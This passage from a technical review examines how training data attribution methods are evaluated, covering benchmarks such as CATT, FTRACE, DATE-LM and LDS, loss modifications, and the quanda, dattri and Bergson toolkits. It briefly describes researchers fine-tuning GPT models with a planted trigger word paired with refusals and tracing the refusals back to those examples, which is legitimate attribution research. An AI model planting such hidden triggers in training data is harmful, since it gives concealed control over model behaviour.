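| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Representation similarity | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

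TRAK's recall falls from about 0.9 to below 0.1 as the number of documents per fact rises from 1 to 50, and adding decoys reduces it to almost zero regardless of that number. On the sorting rules, no gradient-based method scores above 0.32, while BM25 scores 1.00 throughout. BM25 does well because each function has a unique name and each rule has its own set of property words. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that future datasets need to remove this shortcut.

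The paper attributes TRAK's decline to repetition, but other things change along with N. TRAK loses much less recall with the larger projection, so part of the decline comes from compressing the gradients. The number of passes through the data also changes. Every model trains for about 1,000 steps before any decoys are added, which means 200 passes over the documents when N is 1 and four when N is 50.

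Redundancy would also be a problem for a method that estimates leave-one-out effects correctly on average. With fifty documents per fact, those effects are all close to zero, so even small errors can easily be larger than the effects.

### A change of loss, and fewer tokens

Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to two features of the way gradient-based methods score a document. One is the factor 1 − p described earlier, which makes the gradient almost vanish when the model is confident of a token (a word or part of a word). To remove it, they replace the usual loss with the negative log-odds:

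usual loss = −log p

negative log-odds = −log [p / (1 − p)]

The derivative of the usual loss with respect to p is −1/p, and that of the negative log-odds is −1/[p(1 − p)]. Since both losses depend on the model only through p, the chain rule gives

∇(usual loss) = (1 − p) · ∇(negative log-odds)

The two gradients point in the same direction, but the second does not shrink as p approaches 1. The researchers change only the gradients used for attribution, and the model still trains on the usual loss.

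The other feature is that a document's score is the average of its tokens' contributions, and most tokens have nothing to do with the fact. The researchers therefore average only the ten highest contributions.

A made-up example shows why the changes work best together. Suppose a document has 200 tokens, five of which state the fact. Each of those five contributes 10 under the negative log-odds, while the other 195 contribute random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The model gives the five tokens a probability of 0.99 and the others 0.5.

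- Under the usual loss, the five tokens contribute only 0.1 each, or 0.5 in total. The noise from the others has a standard deviation of about 7, so the fact is lost. Picking the ten highest tokens does not help, because the five are not among them.
- Under the negative log-odds, the five contribute 50 in total against noise of about 14. The document now stands out, though not perfectly.
- If the score also uses only the top ten tokens, it is about 6.2, compared with about 2.1 for a document that contains only noise. These averages vary little from one document to the next, so the two are easy to tell apart.

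In one CATT experiment with decoys and 50 documents per fact, Grad-Dot's recall was 0.01. Selecting tokens raised it to 0.30, changing the loss raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across all the settings, making both changes added 35 to 72 percentage points for six methods. On the functions with decoys, the changes moved EK-FAC ahead of BM25, which had scored higher before on the same data. EK-FAC then averaged 1.00 and BM25 averaged 0.96.

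Decoys lower recall partly because they are short. A decoy has about 12 tokens and a real document about 240, so averaging contributions across tokens favours the decoys. With the new loss, summing the contributions instead raised Grad-Dot's recall from 0.05 to 0.85 without any token selection.

TRAK has a further problem because it multiplies each document's score by 1 minus the average probability of its tokens. The models had memorised the real documents, so this factor was below 0.01 for them but close to 0.2 for the decoys. The decoys therefore ranked first for every query. Dropping the factor helped, but standard TRAK still averaged only 0.24 with decoys. It compresses a whole document's gradient at once, so it has no separate token scores to select from.

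The sorting rules remained difficult for every method except BM25, which stayed at 1.00. EK-FAC improved from 0.19 to 0.55, and the rest scored no higher than 0.35. Fine-tuning also damaged the models' general abilities. In the configuration that the researchers checked, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 49.5% to 31.5% after training on the functions and to 19.7% with decoys. Models trained more gently might assign lower probabilities to the training texts, in which case the new loss would improve attribution less.

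### The same change on real text

Yu and colleagues then used retraining to test the new loss on the Wikipedia part of FTRACE. They took 50 facts that mT5 had learned during fine-tuning. For each method, they deleted 11,522 training examples, the same number as were labelled as stating those facts, and fine-tuned again with eight seeds (three for BM25 and the labelled examples). The table shows the fall in accuracy on the 50 facts.

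| How the deleted examples were chosen | Share of labelled examples deleted | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK, as published | 13% | 8 |
| TRAK, new loss | 24% | 40 |
| EK-FAC, usual loss | 17% | 30 |
| EK-FAC, new loss | 27% | 44 |
| Grad-Dot, usual loss | 8% | 7 |
| Grad-Dot, new loss | 17% | 22 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 |
| Labelled as stating the facts | 100% | 9 |

The new loss helps all three methods and makes TRAK's effect almost five times as large. Token selection makes little difference here, adding two points for EK-FAC and one for Grad-Dot.

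The table also shows that tests can disagree about BM25 even within a single dataset. BM25 finds 76% of the labelled examples, far more than any gradient-based method, but deleting the examples it picks does less damage than deleting those picked by EK-FAC or by the other two methods with the new loss. Jiao and colleagues found the same pattern in their version of FTRACE. On Llama 3.1 8B, LESS had a recall of 0.036, compared with 0.866 for BM25. But when they deleted each method's top ten examples and retrained, the model answered 29.3% of the queries correctly without LESS's examples and 39.3% without BM25's.

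This agrees with the earlier experiment by Park and colleagues, but the new runs also cast doubt on its figures. Park and colleagues treated the original model as 100% accurate on the chosen facts. When Yu and colleagues retrained with new seeds and deleted nothing, accuracy on their 50 facts averaged only 86%. The 12% fall that Park and colleagues reported after deleting the labelled texts may therefore be largely training noise. Yu and colleagues measure each fall against these retrained models instead.

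A large fall in accuracy doesn't show that a method found the source of a particular fact. The deletions chosen with the new loss also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same type by 8 to 15 points. The model probably learned from some of the deleted texts what kind of answer a question calls for, such as the name of a broadcaster when the question is about an employer, so deleting them would lower accuracy on the 50 facts and many others. Accuracy on the 50 facts still fell about three times as much, so the rankings are at least partly specific to them.

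### Do the methods rank the data alike?

Two methods can get the same score on a task by finding the same documents or by finding different ones that work equally well. Task scores don't show which happened, so Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared the attributions themselves. They took 12 methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models, and word overlap. They fine-tuned seven language models on each of five datasets and used every method to score 1,000 random training documents from each dataset.

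They measured agreement in three ways:

- Centred kernel alignment (CKA) checks whether two methods treat the same training documents as similar to each other, whatever the query.
- Rank correlation compares two methods' rankings of all 1,000 documents for a query.
- The prediction test draws 2,000 random pairs of documents for a query. From the difference between one method's scores for a pair, a logistic regression predicts which document the other method ranks higher. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

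Methods clustered by family. In the prediction test, the paper reports accuracy consistently above 0.75 only within families, but it also reports 0.56 for one pair of gradient-based methods on a general instruction-tuning dataset. Between families, only pairs of word-overlap and text-embedding methods exceeded 0.65. Rank correlations were lower than the other measures might suggest. They were clearly high only between the two text-embedding models, and negligible between gradient and embedding methods and even between simple gradient similarity and influence functions.

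These patterns were stable across models and datasets. Schoenegger and Roth built a family tree of methods for each combination of model and dataset, and the trees had an average correlation of 0.71 to 0.80, depending on the measure of agreement. The measures agreed with each other much less, and trees based on CKA had a correlation of only 0.05 with those based on rank correlation.

The researchers also read 60 sets of top results. BM25 often matched documents that shared a prompt template. The other methods they examined sometimes grouped refusals with statements of a model's knowledge cutoff date, which are similar in behaviour but not in topic.

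Schoenegger and Roth hypothesise that methods that rank the data differently can do equally well on a task because they still agree on which of two documents matters more. Data selection, for example, may need only such relative judgements. They propose testing whether the pairwise accuracies predict results on real tasks.

Their own test gives this explanation little support. It draws its pairs at random from the same 1,000 documents as the full rankings, so it does not isolate local agreement. Kendall's correlation also depends only on how many pairs two methods put in the same order. The regression uses a single score difference, so for each query it can essentially only keep or reverse the first method's order. An accuracy of 0.75 then corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about 0.5 or −0.5. If the average correlation is nevertheless close to zero, the methods must agree in some cases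 and rank the documents in reverse in others. Anyone substituting one method for another would need to know which case applied to each query.

Agreement between families is also too weak to explain much. An accuracy of 0.65 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.3, positive or negative, and most pairs from different families scored below that.

DATE-LM offers a simpler explanation, which is that two methods can have the same recall at 50 but rank different examples at the top, because recall only counts how many correct examples each method finds in its top 50. In its fact-tracing task on Llama 3.1 8B, representation similarity and gradient similarity had almost identical recall, 0.625 and 0.626. Jiao and colleagues then deleted each method's top ten examples for every altered answer and retrained the model. It still gave the altered answer to 20.2% of the queries after the deletions chosen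 by representation similarity, but to only 1.0% after those chosen by gradient similarity. The comparison wasn't repeated with different seeds, but the gap is large.

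## Has evaluation lagged behind method development, and why?

In the October 2024 paper that introduced quanda, Bareeva and colleagues wrote that research on attribution methods was thriving but "limited effort" had gone into evaluating them. Researchers had built their tests independently and on different assumptions, so results from separate studies were often "not directly comparable". They also wrote that the lack of a unified framework limited trust in the methods and held back their adoption.

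This complaint contains three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that there was too little evaluation, that it was fragmented, and that the field lost trust and users as a result.

Park and colleagues had already objected in 2023 that tests based on a side task, such as finding wrong labels, may depend too much on the details of the task to be easily compared across settings. They proposed LDS as a remedy, so by October 2024 a candidate for a common metric had existed for a year and a half.

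### Was there too little evaluation?

The "limited effort" that Bareeva and colleagues describe is an impression, because they do not count papers. Their strongest evidence is about software. Of five established interpretability libraries they list, only Captum included any attribution methods, and it had no tests for them. Another library, Influenciæ, offered a single evaluation benchmark. In the same month, however, Deng and colleagues released *dattri*, which included a benchmark of nine methods.

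Much more work on evaluation has followed. DATE-LM appeared in 2025, and FakeWiki and CATT in 2026. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of each method's settings, Schoenegger and Roth compared the rankings of 12 methods, and Vary and colleagues corrected LDS for noise. "Limited effort" is no longer a fair description, although Deng and colleagues still called evaluation "a major challenge" for generative models in their 2025 survey.

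Evaluation still lags in the size of the models it can handle. Li and colleagues ran LoRIF on a model with 70 billion parameters, but computed LDS only on one with 124 million. The largest model in Vary and colleagues' retraining banks also has 124 million parameters. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, researchers usually settle for a few retrainings after fine-tuning.

### Are results still hard to compare?

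Five method papers from 2025 and 2026 illustrate current practice, though the sample is too small and non-random to show how common any practice is. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2025) learns how much each part of a network should count when a method compares gradients. *DAUNCE* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trains many slightly perturbed copies of a model and checks whether the losses on a training example and the query rise and fall together. The other three papers are *LoRIF*, the work on Bayesian influence functions by Kreer and colleagues, and *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*.

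| Work | Metric | Model or data | Subsets | Seeds per subset | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2025, text | LDS | GPT2-small, WikiText-103 | 100 | Not stated | TracIn, TRAK, LoGra, EK-FAC |
| The same paper, image generation | LDS | Four image datasets | 64 | Not stated | TracIn, TRAK and three methods for diffusion models |
| Pan and colleagues, images | LDS | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | Not stated | TRAK, EK-FAC, LoGra |
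| The same paper, text | Removal of top examples | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B | None | 3 per removal size | LoGra |
| Kreer and colleagues, images | LDS | CIFAR-10 | 100, in five runs | 1 | EK-FAC, TRAK, gradient product |
| Li and colleagues, 2026, small model | LDS | GPT2-small, WikiText-103 | 100 | 5 | LoGra, TrackStar, EK-FAC, Grad-Dot, representation similarity |
| The same paper, largest model | Tail-patch score | Apertus-70B | None | None | LoGra |
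| *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* | LDS for groups of data | Small transformers, arithmetic | 220 | 2 | Linear, quadratic and kernel models |

All five papers use LDS, as does *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025), and *RL-IF* adapts it to reinforcement learning. The field has therefore largely settled on LDS as the metric for retraining tests, but not on how to run it. The number of subsets ranges from 64 to 2,000, and two of the five papers omit the number of seeds.

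Two of the papers, written by the same four people, test EK-FAC on GPT2-small with 232,585 training sequences, 487 queries and 100 random halves of the data. EK-FAC's LDS is 0.151 in the 2025 paper and 0.394 in the 2026 paper. The 2026 paper averages five models per subset, while the 2025 paper does not mention averaging.

The difference in the number of seeds is unlikely to explain the whole gap. By the earlier noise formula, using five seeds instead of one can raise a correlation by a factor of at most √5 (about 2.24), however noisy the training is, but the actual ratio is 2.6. The software may also have contributed, since the 2025 paper used the version of EK-FAC that comes with the LoGra code.

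The 2025 results also weaken the case for using the tail-patch score as a substitute for LDS. EK-FAC had the highest LDS of the four methods but only the third-highest tail-patch score, at 5.54% against 7.77% for TRAK and 6.34% for LoGra. The 2026 paper reports a strong linear alignment between the two metrics on the same model and dataset.

Results can agree when researchers match their settings. In *Bergson*, a test with 50 queries and 400 retrained copies of GPT-2 gave LDS scores for MAGIC, SOURCE and EK-FAC comparable to the published ones. The researchers had to choose the batch size because the original paper didn't specify it. They also computed an LDS for TrackStar, whose inventors had not reported one.

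The complaint about comparability therefore still holds, but the main obstacle for retraining tests has changed. In this sample, different or unreported settings for the same metric are a bigger problem than the use of different metrics.

### Cost, noise and disagreement about the target

The usual explanation for the lag is that retraining takes too much compute. With 100 subsets and five seeds, LDS requires 500 training runs. Each run uses half the data, so with the same number of passes, the total is about 250 times the compute of the original training. The method of Vary and colleagues reduces the number of retrainings two- to fivefold, but even a fivefold reduction leaves the equivalent of 50 full trainings, which is infeasible for a large language model. Li and colleagues say they did not train their 7- and 70-billion-parameter models themselves because they lacked the resources.

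The compute needed for evaluation also changes what researchers test. Pan and colleagues wanted to know which training examples had taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer 2,000 mathematics questions. Testing each question separately, with six removal sizes and three seeds, would have taken 36,000 fine-tuning runs. They instead summed each training example's scores over all the questions and removed the examples with the highest totals, which took 18 runs per method. This shows whether a method can find examples that help with mathematics in general, but not whether it can find the source of a particular answer.

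Training noise also increases the compute needed for evaluation, because without it one model per subset would be enough. *RL-IF* cites noise as a reason not to rely on leave-one-out tests in reinforcement learning. For LDS, though, noise mostly adds to the compute, since more seeds or a statistical correction can deal with it.

More compute would not settle what the tests should measure. *MathaMAGICal* (2026), which studies how models acquire abilities such as arithmetic, restarts training from a saved state with the data in the same order, so its tests measure the effect on one particular run. The standard LDS measures an average over separate training runs.

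The result also depends on how the model was trained. For an 86-million-parameter model, the method reached an LDS of 0.96 when a small stabilising constant in the Adam optimiser was set to 10⁻⁶. With the constant at zero, the scores were not finite, and at 10⁻⁴ or above, the model no longer learned arithmetic.

The choice of target can determine whether a result counts as a success. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) computed attribution scores from untrained networks with random weights. TRAK still did clearly better than chance on both LDS and the detection of wrong labels, and influence functions and TracIn also beat chance. Zhao and colleagues compare small patches of a generated image with patches of the training images, without using a model, and report results close to those of gradient-based methods.

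The average effect of retraining depends on the data and the training procedure, not on the weights of any one finished model. Scores that ignore those weights can therefore predict it, and a good LDS for them is justified. This should still worry anyone who wants to explain a particular finished model.

### Scattered code and convenient tests

Bareeva and colleagues also blame the software, because implementations of the methods are spread over many repositories. The sample supports this explanation. Pan and colleagues say they left TRAK out of their text experiments because it had no public implementation for language modelling. But Deng and colleagues had run TRAK on a small language model with the *dattri* library in 2024, although that code might not have worked at 7 billion parameters. For EK-FAC, Pan and colleagues used the Kronfluence library instead of the LoGra version, so two papers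 may use different code for the same baseline.

A less comfortable explanation is that researchers choose tests that suit their own methods. The *DAUNCE* paper reports its choices openly, and several of them favour DAUNCE:

- In the LDS test, TRAK gets one model, without the ensemble that its inventors recommend. DAUNCE trains 200 perturbed models, each for one pass over 30% of the data.
- The researchers searched over five learning rates for DAUNCE, but kept the default projection sizes for TRAK and LoGra.
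- In the instruction-following test, they removed between 5,000 and 17,500 of the 20,000 training examples. They explain that they focused on these sizes because the difference from LoGra only became significant from 5,000 upwards.

The last choice is the most serious because they set the range of the test after seeing where the methods differed. DAUNCE was slightly behind LoGra at 5,000 removals and moved ahead only at larger sizes. The mathematics test is better evidence because DAUNCE led there with removals of 500 to 3,000 examples.

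A weak baseline can also make a new method look better than it is. In *Traceprop* (2026), an ensemble of five TRAK checkpoints reaches an LDS of only 0.029 on an image classifier, so even a mediocre method could beat that baseline.

Other evaluation choices have good reasons. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses the tail-patch score because a passage of free text can draw on many sources for its facts, style and structure, and no list of correct documents exists. The researchers then check the score by full retraining. Li and colleagues (2025) address the suspicion that they tuned their weights to LDS by learning the weights without it and showing that the same weights also improve label detection and tail-patch scores.

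### Did weak evaluation push research towards speed?

Yu and colleagues, who built CATT, think the lag has affected the methods. Existing benchmarks use fixed datasets that differ in several ways at once, so researchers can't tell from a bad score what to fix. Yu and colleagues argue that, without useful feedback, researchers have concentrated on making influence approximations faster and more scalable.

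The history of TRAK gives this some support. Its 2023 formula already used the log-odds, but it also contained the factor that Yu and colleagues found in 2026 was better left out. A better diagnostic test might have exposed the problem years earlier.

*LoRIF* (Li et al.) takes nearly the opposite view, that influence functions already supply a good formula and the obstacle is the storage and computing time it requires. On GPT2-small, EK-FAC had a higher LDS than LoRIF (0.394 against 0.343) but took 20 hours to score 487 queries, while LoRIF took under five minutes. Someone with many queries may reasonably accept the lower score.

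Both accounts can be partly right. Large models would have created demand for faster methods even if the tests had been excellent. Improvements in speed and memory use are also much easier to demonstrate, because measuring them requires no retraining or agreement about the correct answer. But the gains from changing the loss suggest that Li and colleagues are too confident about the formula, at least for tracing facts.

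### The precedent of feature attribution

Feature attribution scores the parts of an input, such as the pixels of an image, by their importance to a prediction. Its tests were similarly scattered, and researchers built two toolkits, OpenXAI (2022) and Quantus (2023), to bring them together. Bareeva and colleagues modelled quanda on both. Anna Hedström, first author of the Quantus paper, also co-wrote the quanda paper.

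Feature attribution is a useful comparison because its tests usually take little compute. Deletion and insertion tests, for example, don't require retraining the model. In a deletion test, the evaluator removes the pixels with the highest scores and measures how quickly the prediction weakens. In an insertion test, the evaluator adds those pixels to a blank or blurred image and measures how quickly the prediction recovers.

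Even so, different tests can give conflicting results. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) cites work by Nielsen and colleagues (2023) in which methods that did well on deletion tests did poorly on insertion tests, and the reverse. It also reports persistent problems with standardisation, such as arbitrary cut-offs that change how well a method appears to perform.

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) finds the same difficulties in both fields. It attributes them partly to the compute required, but also to the lack of any universal definition of importance or of ground truth. Evidence from feature attribution suggests that the lack of a definition would still cause trouble even if retraining required no compute. That evidence is weaker on what toolkits can achieve, because the contradiction Nielsen and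 colleagues found dates from the year the Quantus toolkit came out.

### Has poor evaluation held back adoption?

Bareeva and colleagues state in their abstract that the lack of a unified framework limits trust and adoption, but in their introduction they say only that a lack of convenient tools "may in part" explain why few people use the methods. As evidence of low adoption, they cite Nguyen and colleagues (2023), whom they also cite on training noise. They give no usage figures or interviews with people who considered attribution and decided against it.

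Undisclosed training data is a strong rival explanation. Nobody can attribute an answer to documents they can't see, and the companies behind the largest commercial models mostly keep their data private, for competitive, legal and privacy reasons. Pan and colleagues describe their work on OpenAI's models as the first data attribution on proprietary language models. They fine-tuned GPT models through OpenAI's interface on 5,000 questions, 500 of which contained a planted trigger word and were paired with a refusal. They then used their method, DAUNCE, to trace refusals back to the planted examples. But they had supplied all of this data themselves, and better metrics would not have given them access to the models' earlier training data.

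The computation required is another barrier. To prepare 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for attribution on Apertus-70B, LoRIF needed at least 186 hours on two H200 processors. Li and colleagues cut each example to 512 tokens, so the total was under two billion. At the same rate, a trillion tokens of pretraining data would take the two processors about 11 years. A company could spread the work over 2,000 processors and finish in about four days, so this barrier is much higher for university groups than for the developers of large models.

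Potential users also have options that need less compute. BM25 and purpose-built classifiers match or beat attribution on some tasks, and someone who needs only a citation or a filter may not want a causal explanation. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* accepts that attribution should have to beat such alternatives "at matched cost". It argues that attribution's special value is in explanation, because the examples that influenced a model most are not necessarily the ones to train it on next.

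Undisclosed training data is enough to explain why outsiders don't use attribution on closed models. The developers of these models have the data and the processors, so doubts about accuracy could matter more to them, but they can test methods privately and need not reveal which ones they use. The effect of poor evaluation on adoption is easier to study with open models such as Olmo3-7B, whose training data anyone can download. Evidence of how often people use attribution on open models, and why others choose not to, would directly test the claim that poor evaluation limits adoption. Bareeva and colleagues offer no such evidence, so the claim remains plausible but unproven.

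## What have the shared evaluation toolkits unified?

Bareeva and colleagues built quanda to bring the scattered tests together. Deng and colleagues released dattri in the same month, and the research group EleutherAI develops Bergson, which can handle much larger language models. All three are free Python libraries that let a researcher run several attribution methods with the same commands and score them with the same code. They differ in how much of a test they fix in advance.

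### How quanda makes two runs comparable

In quanda, an attribution method is an "explainer", a test is a "metric", and a "benchmark" combines a metric with the model and data it needs.

An explainer wraps a method's own code. It takes a trained model and its training set, and for each batch of queries it returns a table of scores with one row per query and one column per training example. According to quanda's *Quickstart*, someone with a new method only has to write the function that produces this table. A second function, for self-influence, is optional. Without it, quanda scores every training example against the whole training set and keeps only each example's score against itself. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this means computing 2.5 billion scores to obtain 50,000.

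A metric turns the table into a number. With only a metric, the user must still supply the model, the data and any extra information the test requires, such as which labels are wrong. Two people could run the same wrong-label test, one after changing 10% of the labels and the other after changing 30%. A perfect method would score 0.95 in the first test and 0.85 in the second.

A benchmark prevents this by fixing the model's architecture and weights, the training and test data, and the metric's settings. The user supplies only the explainer and its settings. A difference between two scores must then come from the methods, the settings chosen for them, or chance. Users can download a ready-made benchmark or train a new one from a configuration file, which records details such as the optimiser, the number of epochs and any changes to the dataset.

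The benefit is greatest for LDS. According to quanda's *Linear Datamodeling Score (LDS)*, the user downloads 101 models, one trained on the full dataset and one on each of 100 random subsets. quanda can compute the subset models' outputs once and reuse them for every attribution method.

However, because the benchmark uses only one model per subset, training noise lowers all the scores. It can still rank methods fairly, but its scores are not comparable with published ones averaged over five or twenty seeds.

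### The first demonstration, on Tiny ImageNet

Bareeva and colleagues demonstrated quanda with the two altered copies of Tiny ImageNet described earlier, one with the merged cat and dog classes, the yellow boxes and the panda sketches, and the other with 30% wrong labels. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on each copy for 10 epochs. The first model reached 56% accuracy and the second 43%.

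They used the first model for subclass detection, shortcut detection, mixed datasets and top-k cardinality, and the second for finding wrong labels. None of these tests involves retraining, so the demonstration does not show how well any method predicts counterfactual effects.

The comparison covered influence functions, TracIn, TRAK, representer points and random scores. Representer points split the output of a network's last layer into contributions from the training examples. Every method used the same models and data, but two choices put some methods at a disadvantage. TRAK ran with a single model, although Park and colleagues designed it to average over several. Influence functions and TracIn used only the last layer, which holds about 1% of a ResNet-18's parameters. Bareeva and colleagues explain that this kept the computing time manageable and followed the advice of the original papers.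 They concede that both choices made the attributions worse.

Using only the last layer also made the methods more alike. For that layer, an example's gradient is the product of its features h (the activations that enter the layer) and its error e (the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer). If we ignore the bias term, the dot product that TracIn computes becomes

∇L(z) · ∇L(zᵢ) = (h · hᵢ)(e · eᵢ)

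This multiplies the similarity of the two images' features by the similarity of their errors. Representer points also multiply h · hᵢ by the training example's error. Influence functions add an inverse Hessian but use the same features and errors. Three of the four real methods were therefore variations on comparing final-layer features.

The choice of model may also have favoured such comparisons. Both networks were pretrained on the full ImageNet, which includes all of Tiny ImageNet's classes, so they had learned to tell the kinds of cat apart before these were merged. This makes the assumption behind subclass detection more plausible, but a method could pass the test by using what the network learned in pretraining.

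The common interface thus gave every method the same inputs, but the comparison was still unfair to the methods as their inventors designed them. The interface was partly responsible in TRAK's case, because quanda attributes the decisions of one finished model and did not support an ensemble. The TRAK result is relevant to someone who has only one model, but it is little evidence of how TRAK performs with ten.

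Users still have to choose each method's settings. quanda's *Benchmarks Tutorial* compares five methods on handwritten digits, some of which have a white box planted as a shortcut. The user chooses settings such as the layer for representation similarity and the size of TRAK's projection, which the tutorial suggests reducing to save time. Wang and colleagues found that projection size and the damping constant together can change TRAK's LDS considerably, so two people can run the same benchmark and report different scores for "TRAK".

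### What quanda has added since 2024

An early release of quanda included seven ready-made benchmarks, all on MNIST. The current documentation lists 33, of which 24 are for image classifiers, six for BERT on the text classification task QNLI, and three for GPT-2. quanda can now also run methods from *dattri* and Kronfluence, the library that Pan and colleagues used for EK-FAC.

The GPT-2 benchmarks use metrics not in the 2024 version: mean reciprocal rank, recall at k, and the tail-patch score. quanda defines recall as Chang and colleagues do, not as Jiao and colleagues do, so a shared implementation removes one source of confusion.

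The documentation also corrects the interpretation of the model randomisation test, which measures the correlation between the scores from the trained and randomised models. In 2024, Bareeva and colleagues wrote that a lower correlation was better, but the documentation now says that values closer to 0 are better. Under the earlier rule, −0.8 would be better than 0, even though a correlation of −0.8 means that the randomised model's scores still largely determine the ranking, in reverse.

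There is no ready-made LDS benchmark for GPT-2, so a quanda user must retrain GPT-2 to test whether a method's scores predict the effect of removing data. The user can already check whether the method finds texts that state a fact, or texts that raise the probability of an answer when the model trains on them once more.

### What *dattri* provides

*dattri* does have an LDS setting for GPT-2. The library's package page, dattri's *A Library for Efficient Data Attribution*, lists seven ready-made settings:

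| Data and model | Parameters | Training / test examples | Metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 7,840 | 5,000 / 500 | LOO, LDS, wrong labels |
| MNIST, small neural network | 110,000 | 5,000 / 500 | LOO, LDS, wrong labels |
| CIFAR-2 (two classes of CIFAR-10), ResNet-9 | 4.8 million | 5,000 / 500 | LDS |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 4.8 million | 5,000 / 500 | Wrong labels |
| MAESTRO piano music, Music Transformer | 13.3 million | 5,000 / 178 | LDS |
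| Shakespeare, nanoGPT | 10.7 million | 3,921 / 435 | LDS |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 124 million | 4,656 / 481 | LDS |

To attribute their own model, users supply the training loss, the training and test data, and one or more saved checkpoints. They can also choose a different output to attribute. With several checkpoints, TRAK can run as an ensemble.

The MNIST settings show the value of holding the data and methods constant. In the LOO results described earlier, every method beat random scores with logistic regression, but none did with the neural network. Because the images and methods were the same, the difference must come from the network or its training. This would have been harder to conclude from separate papers that each used their own data and code.

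*dattri* has since gained a brittleness test, but none of the ready-made settings includes it.

### Bergson's tests for small and large models

Bergson runs gradient-based methods on language models from Hugging Face, a public repository of models and datasets. The user names the model, the training data and the queries in a configuration file, then chooses a method and its settings. Every command saves its configuration, so someone else can repeat the run.

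Bergson also has its own training program, which leaves out an example by setting the weight of that example's loss to zero. The order and grouping of the data stay the same, so a retrained model can differ from the original only because of the missing data.

A built-in command retrains the model on many subsets and computes LDS. In *Bergson*, the researchers used it on GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText, with 400 retrained models and 50 queries:

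| Method | LDS, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 ± 0.005 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 ± 0.039 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 ± 0.015 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 ± 0.015 |

The intervals come from repeatedly resampling the 400 retrained models and recomputing the scores. None of the intervals overlap, so a different draw of subsets would probably not change the order. The intervals do not account for the choice of queries or settings. For example, TrackStar ran with compressed gradients and EK-FAC with full ones, so the gap between them may partly reflect the compression.

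Judging by MAGIC's score, the retrained models almost certainly shared the original run's seed. If each had used its own seed, even a perfect prediction of the average output would have scored only about 0.85 at the noise level that Vary and colleagues estimated for GPT-2 on WikiText-2. EK-FAC's 0.257 therefore measures how well it predicts one particular run. Vary and colleagues obtained 0.464 for EK-FAC on GPT-2, but they tested predictions of average behaviour. A user who compared the two numbers without checking the seeds could wrongly conclude that one implementation was faulty.

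Retraining a large model hundreds of times to check attribution scores is impractical. According to the Bergson documentation, attribution with EK-FAC or TrackStar takes as much compute as one or two training runs, so checking the scores takes far more compute than producing them. As a substitute, Bergson's *Evaluation* describes a retrieval test with invented facts. The library includes a dataset of these facts and a program to generate more. The test measures how highly a method ranks the texts that logically imply the fact in the query, using mean reciprocal rank and recall at k.

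This tests content, so using it in place of a test of causal influence is risky. On FTRACE, BM25 found far more of the labelled texts than EK-FAC did, but deleting the texts EK-FAC selected damaged the model's answers more.

The researchers checked their work on a 7-billion-parameter model by deleting training data. They fine-tuned the model on 130 million tokens, mostly about biosecurity, and used MAGIC to find the tokens that contributed most to its performance on biosecurity questions. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003. This is direct causal evidence that MAGIC found influential tokens, but the test doesn't measure how well MAGIC ranked the rest.

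A related exercise in Bergson's *Experiment Walkthroughs* tests whether writing style misleads an attribution method. In the training data, 95% of the facts appear only in Shakespearean English and 5% only in pirate talk. Each query uses the opposite style from its fact, so any training text that matches the query's style contains the wrong fact. The best results came from rewriting the query as a plain question and answer, keeping only the gradient of the answer, and applying an inverse Hessian computed from the training data. The result can therefore depend on the wording of the query, which users choose, as well as on the attribution method.

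### What the toolkits standardise and what they leave to the user

| | quanda | *dattri* | Bergson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Every method returns a score for each query and training example | Every method takes the same description of the loss, checkpoints and output | Shared commands and configuration files for gradient-based methods |
| Data | Fixed in 33 benchmarks | Fixed in seven settings | Invented facts for the retrieval test; otherwise the user's choice |
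| Trained models | Supplied, including 100 subset models for each LDS benchmark | Supplied for the ready-made settings | The user trains them, with Bergson's program if desired |
| Metric settings | Fixed within a benchmark | Fixed within a ready-made setting | The user chooses the queries and the number of retrainings |
| Tuning budget | Left to the user | Left to the user | Left to the user, with default settings |
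| Uncertainty | One score per run in the documented examples | No intervals among the listed metrics | Intervals over retrained models in the published results |

None of the toolkits limits how much more a researcher may tune one method than another. The toolkits' lack of error estimates can also mislead. One example in quanda's quickstart guide scores a method on only 16 test images to save time. If a method passes on half the images, its score has a standard error of 0.125, which is larger than many of the gaps papers report between methods.

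Neither Bergson nor *dattri* combines scale with ready-made benchmarks. The Bergson paper compares the two on one machine with eight A100 processors, where Bergson could compute Grad-Dot scores for a model with 72 billion parameters, while *dattri* stopped at 1.5 billion. But Bergson lacks the ready-made benchmarks that *dattri* provides. DATE-LM, by Jiao and colleagues, fills part of this gap for language models with trained checkpoints and a public leaderboard.

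### Does any toolkit relate one metric to another?

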